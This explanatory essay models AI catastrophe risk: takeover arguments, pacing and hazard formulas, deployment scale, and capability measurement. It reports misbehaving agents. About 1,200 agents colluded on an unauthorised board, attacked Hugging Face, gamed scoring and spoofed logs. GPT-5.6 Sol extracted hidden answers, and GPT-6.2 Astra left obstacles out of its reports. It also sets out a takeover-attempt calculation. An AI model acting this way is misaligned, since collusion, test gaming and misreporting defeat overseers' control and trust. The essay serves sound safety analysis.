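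MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) bases its answer mainly on what an AI would be able to do. It compares the AI, at a minimum, to a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as humans, and so do about 200 years' worth of thinking each week. Experiments would slow them down, but MIRI expects them to find ways to need fewer. In a conflict, humanity would be like an 11th-century army facing a modern one.

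MIRI's writers also think AI is unlikely to stay near human ability for long. Within about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. AI runs on faster hardware than the brain, developers can expand it by adding chips, and it could help improve itself. If it quickly passed human ability, people would have little time to use moderately capable systems or learn from them.

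Finally, MIRI expects developers' safeguards against superintelligence to fail. Many of the problems in controlling superintelligence do not appear in systems too weak to be a threat, so developers would have to solve them on the first attempt, when a failure could kill everyone. Exposure hardly matters here because one such system, used briefly, could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

#### What if human-level AI lasts for years?

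Other safety researchers reply that AI rarely jumps from incompetent to unbeatable. Chess programs took decades to get from decent play to beating the world champion. If AI stayed near the level of human experts for several years, people would see what it can do before superintelligence arrived, and would probably take the danger more seriously. They could study human-level systems to learn when harmful aims appear, and use them to improve computer security and do safety research. These systems would also bring risks, but people would have a better chance of containing them.

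How well people can prepare depends on when AI begins to want power at people's expense and when it becomes able to take that power. If AI wants power long before it can take it, researchers can study the problem in systems too weak to succeed. If AI is able to take power long before it wants to, people will have very capable systems without hostile aims to help them prepare. The situation is worst if both happen at nearly the same time, but MIRI's critics see no strong reason to expect that.

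Defenders of MIRI's view answer that slower progress does not remove the critical attempt, because people must eventually apply what they learned from weaker systems to one strong enough to defeat them. A weaker system may also behave well only because it knows it can't yet win. The critics accept that people can never fully test a system under those conditions beforehand, but they don't accept that the lessons will therefore probably fail, since engineers often rely on machines in conditions that differ from the tests. The concern is much stronger if the weaker systems are already hiding their aims, so the main dispute is about those systems' motives.

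Even if AI improves steadily for years, it could go from probably losing a conflict with humanity to probably winning it over a fairly narrow range of ability. In chess, for example, under the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points below an opponent scores about 9% of the available points on average, and one rated 400 points above scores about 91%. The curve relating rating difference to average score is steep in the middle, like the fragility curves for nuclear plants.

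MIRI's weakest premise is that AI will spend only a short time at human level, partly because the length of that time depends on when it is taken to begin. Greenblatt told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI could already match mediocre machine learning researchers. If AI takes over all AI research around 2030, about four years will have passed since it reached that mediocre level, and it may need only one more year to beat people at everything. A long period in which AI equalled the best human researchers without greatly surpassing them would be evidence against MIRI's view. Good behaviour by weak systems would be weaker evidence, because MIRI expects superintelligence to behave well until it can win.

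### How easy would takeover have to be?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI takeover depend heavily on the assumption that an AI system could take over easily, by many routes and with almost no chance of failure. Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) calls the ability to kill or disempower all of humanity a decisive strategic advantage. The advantage is unilateral if one AI agent could succeed without help from others. He ties the first critical try to the first moment when AI has such an advantage, if that moment ever comes.

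For less powerful systems, Carlsmith argues, trying to take over might not be worthwhile. Suppose a system assigns a value S to a successful takeover, including whatever it dislikes about the way there, a lower value F to a failed attempt, and a value B to the best thing it could do peacefully. If its chance of success is p, it gains by trying only when

pS + (1 − p)F > B, or equivalently p > (B − F) / (S − F).

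With invented values of 100 for success (S), 0 for failure (F) and 90 for the peaceful option (B), an AI would try to take control only if its chance of success were above 90%. If the peaceful option were worth only 30, a chance above 30% would be enough. If B were still 90 but the AI disliked harming people so much that S fell to 85, it would never try, because the peaceful option would be better even if success were certain.

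As p approaches 100%, the value of failure stops affecting the decision, and any slight preference for takeover is enough. A system with many routes to takeover could also look for one it had no objection to. A system's motive for takeover therefore depends partly on its capabilities, and a system with fixed aims could be peaceful at one capability level and dangerous at a higher one. This supports MIRI's view that extremely capable systems are the most dangerous, but it makes moderately capable ones look less threatening than a general argument about the usefulness of power would suggest. People could also reduce the risk from moderately capable systems, for example by making peaceful cooperation more attractive or strengthening a system's objections to harm.

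Some critics go further and argue that even very capable AI might prefer to get rich lawfully, because war is expensive and other AI systems could side with humanity. MIRI replies that trade lasts only while both sides gain more from it than from force. People stopped relying on horses once they had cars, and a superintelligence could likewise replace human workers with more copies of itself. But that reply again assumes a system strong enough to win with few losses.

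Carlsmith's calculation works only if an AI judges its chances of taking over fairly accurately. A system that overestimates them might try too soon, and one with poor prospects if it stays peaceful might try despite long odds. Such attempts would usually fail but could still do great damage, which would shift some of the expected harm to lower capability levels. If systems with almost no chance of success often tried anyway, that would show the calculation is a poor guide to their behaviour. People could also lose control without a takeover attempt, by handing over so many decisions to AI that they could no longer take them back.

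### Why "human level" is a poor marker

All these views use human ability as a reference point, but AI could become dangerous without matching people at everything. Early chess programs beat grandmasters by searching far more moves, though the grandmasters probably had better intuition. Superhuman Go programs later lost to amateurs who exploited a blind spot that a good human player wouldn't have had. Similarly, an AI system might gain power through hacking, speed and sheer numbers while remaining worse than most people at some ordinary tasks. Those weaknesses are reassuring only if the system needs the skills it lacks to gain power.

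MIRI also rejects the label "human-level", because it expects weak AI to be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. AI may begin to speed up research, form its own aims, and become able to take over at three different levels of capability, and someone who waits for "human-level" AI could miss all three.

Redwood Research instead measures capability by how much AI speeds up AI research, which is closer to what makes AI dangerous in Greenblatt's argument. If AI does its share of the research almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, AI has to do two-thirds of the work to triple the pace and nine-tenths to increase it tenfold. By Greenblatt's guesses, the risk is 20 times as high at the tenfold speed-up as at the threefold one, although people still do part of the work at both.

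Greenblatt and Cotton-Barratt also disagree less once the label is dropped. Greenblatt expects the first AI that can do all of AI research to be far better than people at tasks with quick feedback and about as good as them at the rest. Cotton-Barratt could reasonably call such an AI a mild superintelligence.

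## How do the speed of progress and the scale of deployment change the result?

Researchers who agreed on how dangerous each level of AI capability is could still disagree about which level contributes most to expected harm, because that also depends on exposure, which is time multiplied by scale. For example, 10,000 copies of a model running for six months add up to 5,000 copy-years, the same as 5,000 copies running for a year. The basic formula treats time and scale as interchangeable, but they can affect risk differently. Some danger comes from moving to a new level, regardless of how long people stay there. And a thousand copies running at once can fail together or work together, which a single copy can't do however long it runs.

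### State hazard and step hazard

State hazard is danger that accrues for each month that systems of a given capability level are in use. The longer people run a model, the more chances it has to act against its developer's intentions. Step hazard is danger that accrues for each unit of capability gained, for instance because developers train a stronger model whose behaviour nobody yet knows. For a mountaineer, state hazard would be the danger of each day spent high up, and step hazard the danger of each stretch climbed. The comparison comes from the economist Li Gan, who in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) combines the two hazards in one formula:

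λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

The hazard rate λ is the chance per month that people irreversibly lose control of AI, given that they have not already lost it. F is capability on a scale from 0 to 1, and dF/dt is how fast it rises. The state hazard h(F) is measured per month, and the step hazard k(F) is measured per unit of capability. Earlier, h stood for expected harm, but here it is a rate of catastrophe. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves both hazards.

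Suppose a developer crosses a fifth of the capability scale in two months, with h at 0.03, k at 0.3 and no safety knowledge. State hazard and step hazard each add up to 0.06. If the developer takes four months instead, state hazard doubles to 0.12 while step hazard stays at 0.06. Going slower without gaining safety knowledge therefore increases the danger. A complete pause removes step hazard for as long as it lasts, but state hazard continues.

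### Where the numbers in the pacing models come from

Gan's model covers the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. He assumes that this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both numbers come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group is highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of making AI safe, and gives the numbers only "for the sake of example". In the same example, the chance of takeover falls to around 40% if a government limits the risk that each of three leading companies may take to an average of roughly 1% a month.

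Nobody has measured these quantities. Gan calls the numbers judgments and mentions much lower estimates. One group of forecasters put the chance of AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, while surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5% to 10% for similar outcomes.

Gan also has to assume where the danger lies on the capability scale. He makes half of it state hazard and half step hazard, and puts three-quarters of the total in the upper half of the scale. Because AI speeds up AI research in the model, a developer at full speed takes about 15 months to cross the lower half and only three months to cross the upper half. Because he assumes the three-quarters share, the model is not evidence that the strongest systems dominate expected harm.

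Even with that input, the upper half accounts for only 61% of the chance of catastrophe, because catastrophe has a 29% chance of coming earlier. If the total risk were 10% instead of 75%, the upper half's share would be 74%.

Safety research helps in the model because its results keep protecting later, stronger systems. A month of research with 5% of a company's computing power removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan chose this rate so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, the AI Futures Project's figure for capped risk. He therefore fitted one of the model's most important numbers to a guess about a somewhat different policy.

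### Slowing down at one level

An invented example shows how pace affects each level's contribution. AI spends nine months at a level with a hazard of 0.005 a month, six months at a level with 0.02 and three months at a level with 0.05. Suppose all of this is state hazard. Multiplying each hazard by the months spent at that level gives cumulative hazards of 0.045, 0.12 and 0.15, which total 0.315. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.315), or 27%. It is lower than 31.5% because only the first catastrophe counts.

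The lowest level contributes 4.4 percentage points. The middle level contributes 10.8 points, the product of a 95.6% chance of reaching it and an 11.3% chance of catastrophe there. The highest level contributes 11.8 points (84.8% × 13.9%). The table shows what happens if developers spend six more months at one level.

| Pace | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level | Total chance of catastrophe |
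|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine, six and three months | 4.4% | 10.8% | 11.8% | 27.0% |
| Six more months at the middle level, nothing learned | 4.4% | 20.4% | 10.5% | 35.3% |
| Six more months at the middle level, hazard at the highest level cut by 80% | 4.4% | 20.4% | 2.2% | 27.0% |
| Six more months at the lowest level, both later hazards halved | 7.2% | 5.4% | 6.3% | 18.9% |

In the first row, the middle and highest levels matter about equally. Six more months at the middle level raise its share of the risk from 40% to 58%. If developers use that time to make the highest level much safer, the middle level's share reaches 75%, but the total risk is the same as it was without the extra months. In the last row, the lowest level contributes the most, even though a month there is still the least dangerous. The level that contributes most can therefore be the one where people chose to wait, and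 waiting may still have been worthwhile.

If all the danger at the middle level were step hazard, spending six more months there would add nothing to that level's contribution. Estimates of which capability ranges contribute most to expected harm therefore need to separate step hazard from hazard that accumulates over time. So far, researchers have only assumed how the danger divides between the two.

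Policymakers are already considering extra time at particular levels. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies may use a powerful new model to build its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. In the example, a three-month wait at the middle level adds 0.06 to the cumulative hazard. The wait would do more harm than good unless developers used it to cut the hazard at the highest level by at least 40%. For a wait at the lowest level, a 6% cut in later hazards would be enough. A company could also reduce the added exposure by running fewer copies of the model during the wait.

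### When extra time helps most

Gan calculates how much cumulative hazard a short pause removes for each month it lasts:

m × A − w,

where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the hazard that still lies ahead, and w is the monthly state hazard of the current model. At the start of the 18 months this comes to 0.117, out of a total of 1.386. The benefit shrinks as development goes on, because the current model gets more dangerous and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. After about month 16, pausing makes catastrophe more likely.

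The AI Futures Project cares most about slowing down late, because moving too fast is riskiest then and smarter AI could help with safety research. Its disagreement with Gan's basic result depends on how far lessons from weaker models carry over to stronger ones and how much better safety research becomes as AI improves, neither of which is known.

Gan models a 12-month pause, varying how productive safety research is over time and how long its lessons last. If research is equally productive throughout and its lessons last, pausing at the beginning is best and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and half of the early lessons stop being useful, starting in month 9 is best. The chance of catastrophe is then 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause, so in this scenario pausing at all matters much more than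 choosing the best month.

If safety research achieves nothing, a limit on capability research that stretches the 18 months to 30 raises the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points, because AI spends longer at every level. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers it by almost five points. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the developer crosses the later levels faster afterward. It therefore spends more time with a fairly safe model and less with dangerous ones. This result depends on step hazard rising only in proportion to speed. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, an early pause could instead raise the chance of catastrophe.

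Competition may prevent companies from choosing a safer pace. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares three companies racing for a commercial prize with three that follow a common limit on capability research, set to maximise their joint payoff. The racing companies take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common limit, the companies take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%, because safety knowledge has much more time to build up. These results depend on the same guesses as before. If most danger came from running models and safety research did little, taking 69 months would be worse than taking 18.

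### From one use to a million

Let q be the chance that one use of a model leads to a certain failure. The chance that it doesn't is 1 − q. If a model has n independent uses, the chance that none of them fails is (1 − q)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

A one-in-a-million failure has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a million uses. In 100,000 uses the chance is about 10%, and in ten million it is almost 100%.

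For losses that can recur, such as frauds, expected harm keeps growing with scale. It equals n × q × the loss from each failure, where n is the number of uses and q is the chance that each use fails. If q is one in a million, one million uses lead to one failure on average, and ten million lead to ten. For a catastrophe that would end all further use, the relevant measure is the chance of at least one failure, which levels off as n grows.

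Real uses are not equally risky. If use i has a chance p_i of failure, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n).

Suppose one query in 1,000 has a 5% chance of getting a harmful answer from a model and all other queries are harmless. A developer who tries 100 random queries has a 99.5% chance of seeing no harmful answers. Over 10,000 queries, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 39%.

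#### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Developers test models on hundreds or thousands of queries, but the public may send billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict from such small tests how a model will behave in deployment. It estimates each query's chance of producing a harmful answer, which can be well above zero even if the model refused every time it was tested. It then studies how the highest of these chances grows as more queries are added.

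The growth follows a fairly regular pattern. Let p be the highest chance found among n queries. Each time n grows tenfold, −ln p shrinks by about the same factor. Suppose the highest chance is 0.01% among 100 queries and 0.1% among 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by a quarter with each further tenfold increase, the highest chance will be about 0.6% among 10,000 queries and 2% among 100,000. The researchers fit the pattern to the ten riskiest queries in a test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

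They tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using several of Anthropic's models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest chance among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, including tests with only 100 queries, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the true value about a third of the time. A simpler method, which extrapolates from the whole range of queries instead of only the riskiest, underestimated it 72% of the time.

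The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in a whole deployment. This chance can be high even when no single query is very risky, because many small chances add up. Their forecasts from 1,000 test queries were typically off by a factor of about 20, and the simpler method's forecasts by a factor of about 300.

The method also worked on a different kind of danger. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write 100,000 sets of instructions that give a model various jobs and personalities. They gave the model these instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved, for example, gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest chance of choosing such an answer were off by five percentage points on average. A model may act differently in a real task than its answers to these questions suggest.

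These experiments covered at most 500,000 queries, far fewer than a popular model receives in a day. Jones and colleagues also assumed that test queries resemble real ones, but attackers adjust their requests until something works, so their success could rise faster than forecast. The forecasts cover only how often a model misbehaves, so analysts would still have to estimate the damage. A 20-fold error could easily change which of two capability levels appears to contribute more.

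### Copies that fail together

The 63% figure above assumes independent uses, but copies of one model have the same trained parameters. An unusual input that makes one copy misbehave will probably affect the others too, and an attacker who finds a trick can use it on all of them. Copies in one company also tend to run under the same monitoring software, so a gap in that software can let misbehavior by any of them go undetected.

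When agents' failures are correlated, they occur in fewer years but involve more agents at once. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 0.1% chance of turning against their operator in a year. On average, one agent a year does so, whether or not the failures are correlated. If the failures are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one agent fails in a given year, but only about one chance in nine million that ten or more do. If the agents always fail together, there is a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 fail and a 99.9% chance that none do.

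The effect of linked failures on expected harm depends on how the damage adds up. If each failing agent causes $1 million of damage, the expected loss is $1 million a year whether failures are linked or independent. But if operators can easily stop a few rogue agents, while ten at once would cause a catastrophe, then catastrophe is about 9,000 times as likely with linked failures as with independent ones. This is a reason to expect a widely used model to contribute more catastrophic harm than its record of small, isolated failures suggests.

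Shared parameters also make faults easier to correct, because a company that discovers one can withdraw or repair every copy on its own computers at once. It cannot do this for downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

### A few strong copies or many weaker ones

Access affects how many copies run and how dangerous each one is. Developers may run a new model internally on a small scale but give it access to their code and computers. A public version has far more users and stronger filters. The invented figures below compare two capability levels.

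| Model and access | Copy-years | Expected deaths per million copy-years | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model, internal use | 10,000 | 20,000 | 200 |
| Stronger model, public access with filters | 2 million | 500 | 1,000 |
| Weaker model, public access with filters | 50 million | 4 | 200 |
| Weaker model, open weights | 10 million | 60 | 600 |

The stronger model accounts for 60% of expected deaths, although people use the weaker one about 30 times as much. If the developer keeps the stronger model for internal use, its share drops to 20%. Its 10,000 copy-years of internal use then cause as many expected deaths as 50 million copy-years of public access to the weaker model.

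Holding a model back works only until someone else releases an equally strong one. If another developer publishes the weights of such a model and people run it for 1 million copy-years, at 5,000 expected deaths per million copy-years, that adds 5,000 expected deaths and raises the stronger level's share to 89%. A very large model needs expensive hardware, which limits the number of copies at first, but this limit loosens as hardware gets cheaper.

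People may be able to download something close to today's best AI systems within a year. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind American ones, and Chinese companies produce many of the strongest open-weight models. The one-year figure is a rough inference, because the estimate covers Chinese AI in general and doesn't separate open models from closed ones.

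Slowing the leading companies would also slow the others. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely, for instance by training on the outputs of American models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a country six months behind gets about 81% of its initial progress from the leader, and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader paused. But a long pause gives less protection as computing power grows. If both countries paused for two years and the weaker one then secretly resumed, it could catch up in under six months. A safeguard at one company can therefore delay everyone's exposure to a given level of AI capability, but only for a limited time.

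### What 1,200 agents did together

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) describes what two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found when they spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

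The exposure was tiny by the usual measures. The period was 7 to 13 July, according to Greenblatt's 2026 summary of the same title. Even if every agent had run for the whole week, the total would be only 23 agent-years. No member of the public was using the system, so a regulator who measured scale by the number of users would have missed it.

The agents were also far from independent. About 95% of them ran the same unreleased OpenAI model, and the rest ran another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The agents all had the same task and could read one another's messages. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell how many would have joined the attack if they had been isolated.

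Communication let the agents build on one another's work. Greenblatt describes how they developed a way to cheat throughout the test within four hours, then spent days working together to make the scoring system accept it. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of finding a way around a safeguard. If they work alone, an average of one agent gets around it. If the first to succeed tells the others, there is a 63% chance that all 100 get around it, so the average rises to 63. Doubling the number of cooperating agents can therefore more than double the harm. An analyst using the basic formula would have to estimate conditional harm separately for each scale of deployment.

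The incident is difficult to apply to ordinary use because of the test conditions. According to OpenAI's account in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the test included a model that refused fewer requests than usual. The task was to exploit software flaws, and the agents seem to have been trying to find out how the scoring worked. A single incident can't show how often such behaviour occurs, but it is much better evidence that copies can cooperate when their operator has tried to keep them apart.

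Even the records of such incidents may be unreliable. The agents tried to tamper with logs, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. If agents can alter the logs, developers who use them to count failures will underestimate how often failures happen. Developers who test one copy at a time may also underestimate what a model can do, because a thousand copies working together could complete tasks that no single copy can.

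## Can AI capability be measured as a single quantity?

A single number is good enough to rank most general-purpose AI models and track their progress, but it is a poor guide to where expected harm peaks. The formula for expected harm puts every system at one level c on one scale. That works best if the abilities behind different harms rise together, scores depend little on how researchers run the tests, and equal distances on the scale mean equal gains in ability. Abilities mostly rise together, but test conditions can change a score enormously, and nobody has found a scale with equal steps.

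### How the Epoch index combines many tests

Models that do well on mathematics tests usually also do well on tests of coding and science. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use this pattern to put models and tests on one scale. The research group Epoch AI uses their method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method gives each model m a capability C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. It then predicts the model's score:

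score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, similar to a fragility curve. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. With a steeper slope, scores climb from near 0% to near 100% over a narrower range of capability. Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, GPT-4 would score 17% and GPT-5 would score 93%.

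Nobody can observe a model's capability or a benchmark's difficulty directly, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce the actual scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because many models were scored on several of the same benchmarks, the method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common.

A single number per model predicts its benchmark scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explains 81% of the variation on average. It also explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a separate measure of capability, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. Ho and colleagues cite another analysis of nearly the same data, in which two factors, general ability and "Claudiness", account for most of the variation. Claudiness is a mix of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics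 that is common in Anthropic's Claude models.

These results probably overstate how closely abilities are correlated. Newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, so a sample that covers several years will show strong correlations even if today's models differ a lot in what they do best.

The best models gained about 0.55 units a year on this scale. Epoch's published index uses larger numbers and has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). METR used Anthropic's version to study that company's models and found that they have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using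 AI to speed up its own development?*

### Capability as the length of a task

METR measures capability in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task that an AI agent would complete half the time, where length means how long a human expert needs. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve that can be written as

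P(success) = σ(β × (log H − log t)).

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, H is the agent's horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time), and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

Human time is only a rough measure of how hard a task is for AI. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

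The trend in time horizons is more certain than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10%. But if METR's timings were consistently wrong by as much as people typically differ from each other, every horizon would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size would matter little for forecasting progress, but it would matter a lot for judging whether a particular model has reached a dangerous level.

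Estimates for strong models are especially imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR calls estimates above 16 hours on that set of tasks unreliable. In November 2026 it published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which warns that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

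### Abilities do not rise evenly

METR's update also added tasks that require judgement, and models did much worse on them. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train a model intensively on problems whose answers a computer can check, but this is much harder for problems like choosing a research direction.

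OpenAI has found that its agents' success rates vary widely across its own research tasks. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of models, 29% of those that involved building environments for training and testing models, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run models. iXBT reports that, overall, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A curve through those two figures would put the 50% success point at a little over two hours, about a fifth of METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

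Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmark horizons badly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give the agents and may choose harder ones as the agents improve. Which horizon is the better guide to risk depends on the harmful task. Someone trying to exploit a software flaw learns quickly whether the attempt worked, as in METR's tests. Running a secret operation for months is probably more like messy office work.

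### The same model can score 62.7% or 99.9%

A harness, or scaffold, is the software that connects a model to a task, gives it tools and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 test is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also by ARC Prize, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

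The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the second harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. People who ignore the harness can badly misjudge progress. As TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra's best was 62.7%.

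Astra's score on the standard harness lets ARC Prize compare it with other models under equal conditions, and its other score shows what it can do with its developer's own tools. A risk estimate should be based on the combination of model and harness that people will actually use. A skilled attacker will look for the best harness, while most customers will accept the default. One model can therefore belong at several capability levels, each with its own exposure. If somebody publishes a better harness, millions of existing copies could move to a higher level without new training.

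*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes when Astra has to answer without first writing out its reasoning. For loss of control, this horizon may matter more than the usual one, because people can't monitor reasoning that a model never writes down.

### Tendencies are not abilities

What a system tends to do is hard to separate from what it can do, even in a test meant to measure only ability. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends on how METR scores such attempts.

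| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The horizon differs by a factor of 24 between the first and the last. In Ho and colleagues' formula for converting between the two measures, each additional unit of capability multiplies the horizon by about 40, so a factor of 24 corresponds to 0.86 units. That is more than 80% of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5, although the formula may not hold for horizons this long.

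Scoring cheating as failure makes sense when the question is whether the model can do the assigned work, but it could mislead someone worried about loss of control, because finding a hidden answer takes skill and shows a willingness to break rules. METR focused this evaluation on ability because it thinks current models' limited ability does more than their tendencies to prevent catastrophic loss of control, but it expects tendencies to matter more as models improve. A METR progress report (2026) lists tests of tendencies as a new area of work.

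Tendencies can also change between models of similar ability, or get worse as ability improves. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports (OpenAI's safety document, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

Some harm comes from too little capability. Chin distinguishes cases where a model succeeds at something people don't want from cases where it fails at something they do want. As capability improves, a system that helps run a power grid might cause fewer accidental blackouts, while a system that helps saboteurs might cause more deliberate ones. Total harm could then peak at both low and high capability.

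### Stretching the scale moves the peak

Even a perfectly reliable test of one ability would not necessarily have equal steps like a thermometer's. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has them. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. METR's time horizon has the same weakness. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks get only slightly harder for AI as the time humans need for them rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

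Unequal steps in a capability scale matter when researchers look for the level where risk peaks. With invented figures, the table below divides 1,000 expected deaths among bands of AI systems grouped by time horizon. One column divides each band's deaths by its width in hours, and the next divides them by the number of doublings the band spans.

| Time horizon | Expected deaths | Share | Deaths per hour of horizon | Deaths per doubling |
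|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 hours | 100 | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| 2–8 hours | 300 | 30% | 50 | 150 |
| 8–64 hours | 600 | 60% | 11 | 200 |

Measured in hours, risk is most concentrated among the weakest systems. Measured in doublings, it is most concentrated among the strongest. Nothing about the systems or the deaths has changed. In general, if g(c) is the harm per unit of an old scale c, and u = f(c) is a new scale that rises with c, then the harm per unit of the new scale is

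g(c) / f′(c),

where f′(c) is how much the new scale stretches the old one at that point. Where the new scale stretches most, the same harm spreads over more units and looks thinner. Adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the peak at the same model. Only uneven stretching moves it.

The Epoch index rises roughly with the logarithm of the time horizon, so a graph of risk against that index would look more like the last column. A scale based on Fithian's results would compress horizons of 2 to 30 minutes into a very narrow range, so the graph would show a sharp spike there if systems in that range did much harm.

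The share of harm from systems between two named models is the same on all these scales. Suppose one model has a horizon of 8 hours, another has a horizon of 64, and systems between them account for 60% of the deaths. That share stays at 60% whether analysts count hours or doublings. The claim "systems no more capable than GPT-5 account for 40% of expected harm" therefore doesn't depend on the choice of scale, unlike "risk peaks at 2.4 on the index", provided that people agree which systems are more capable than GPT-5.

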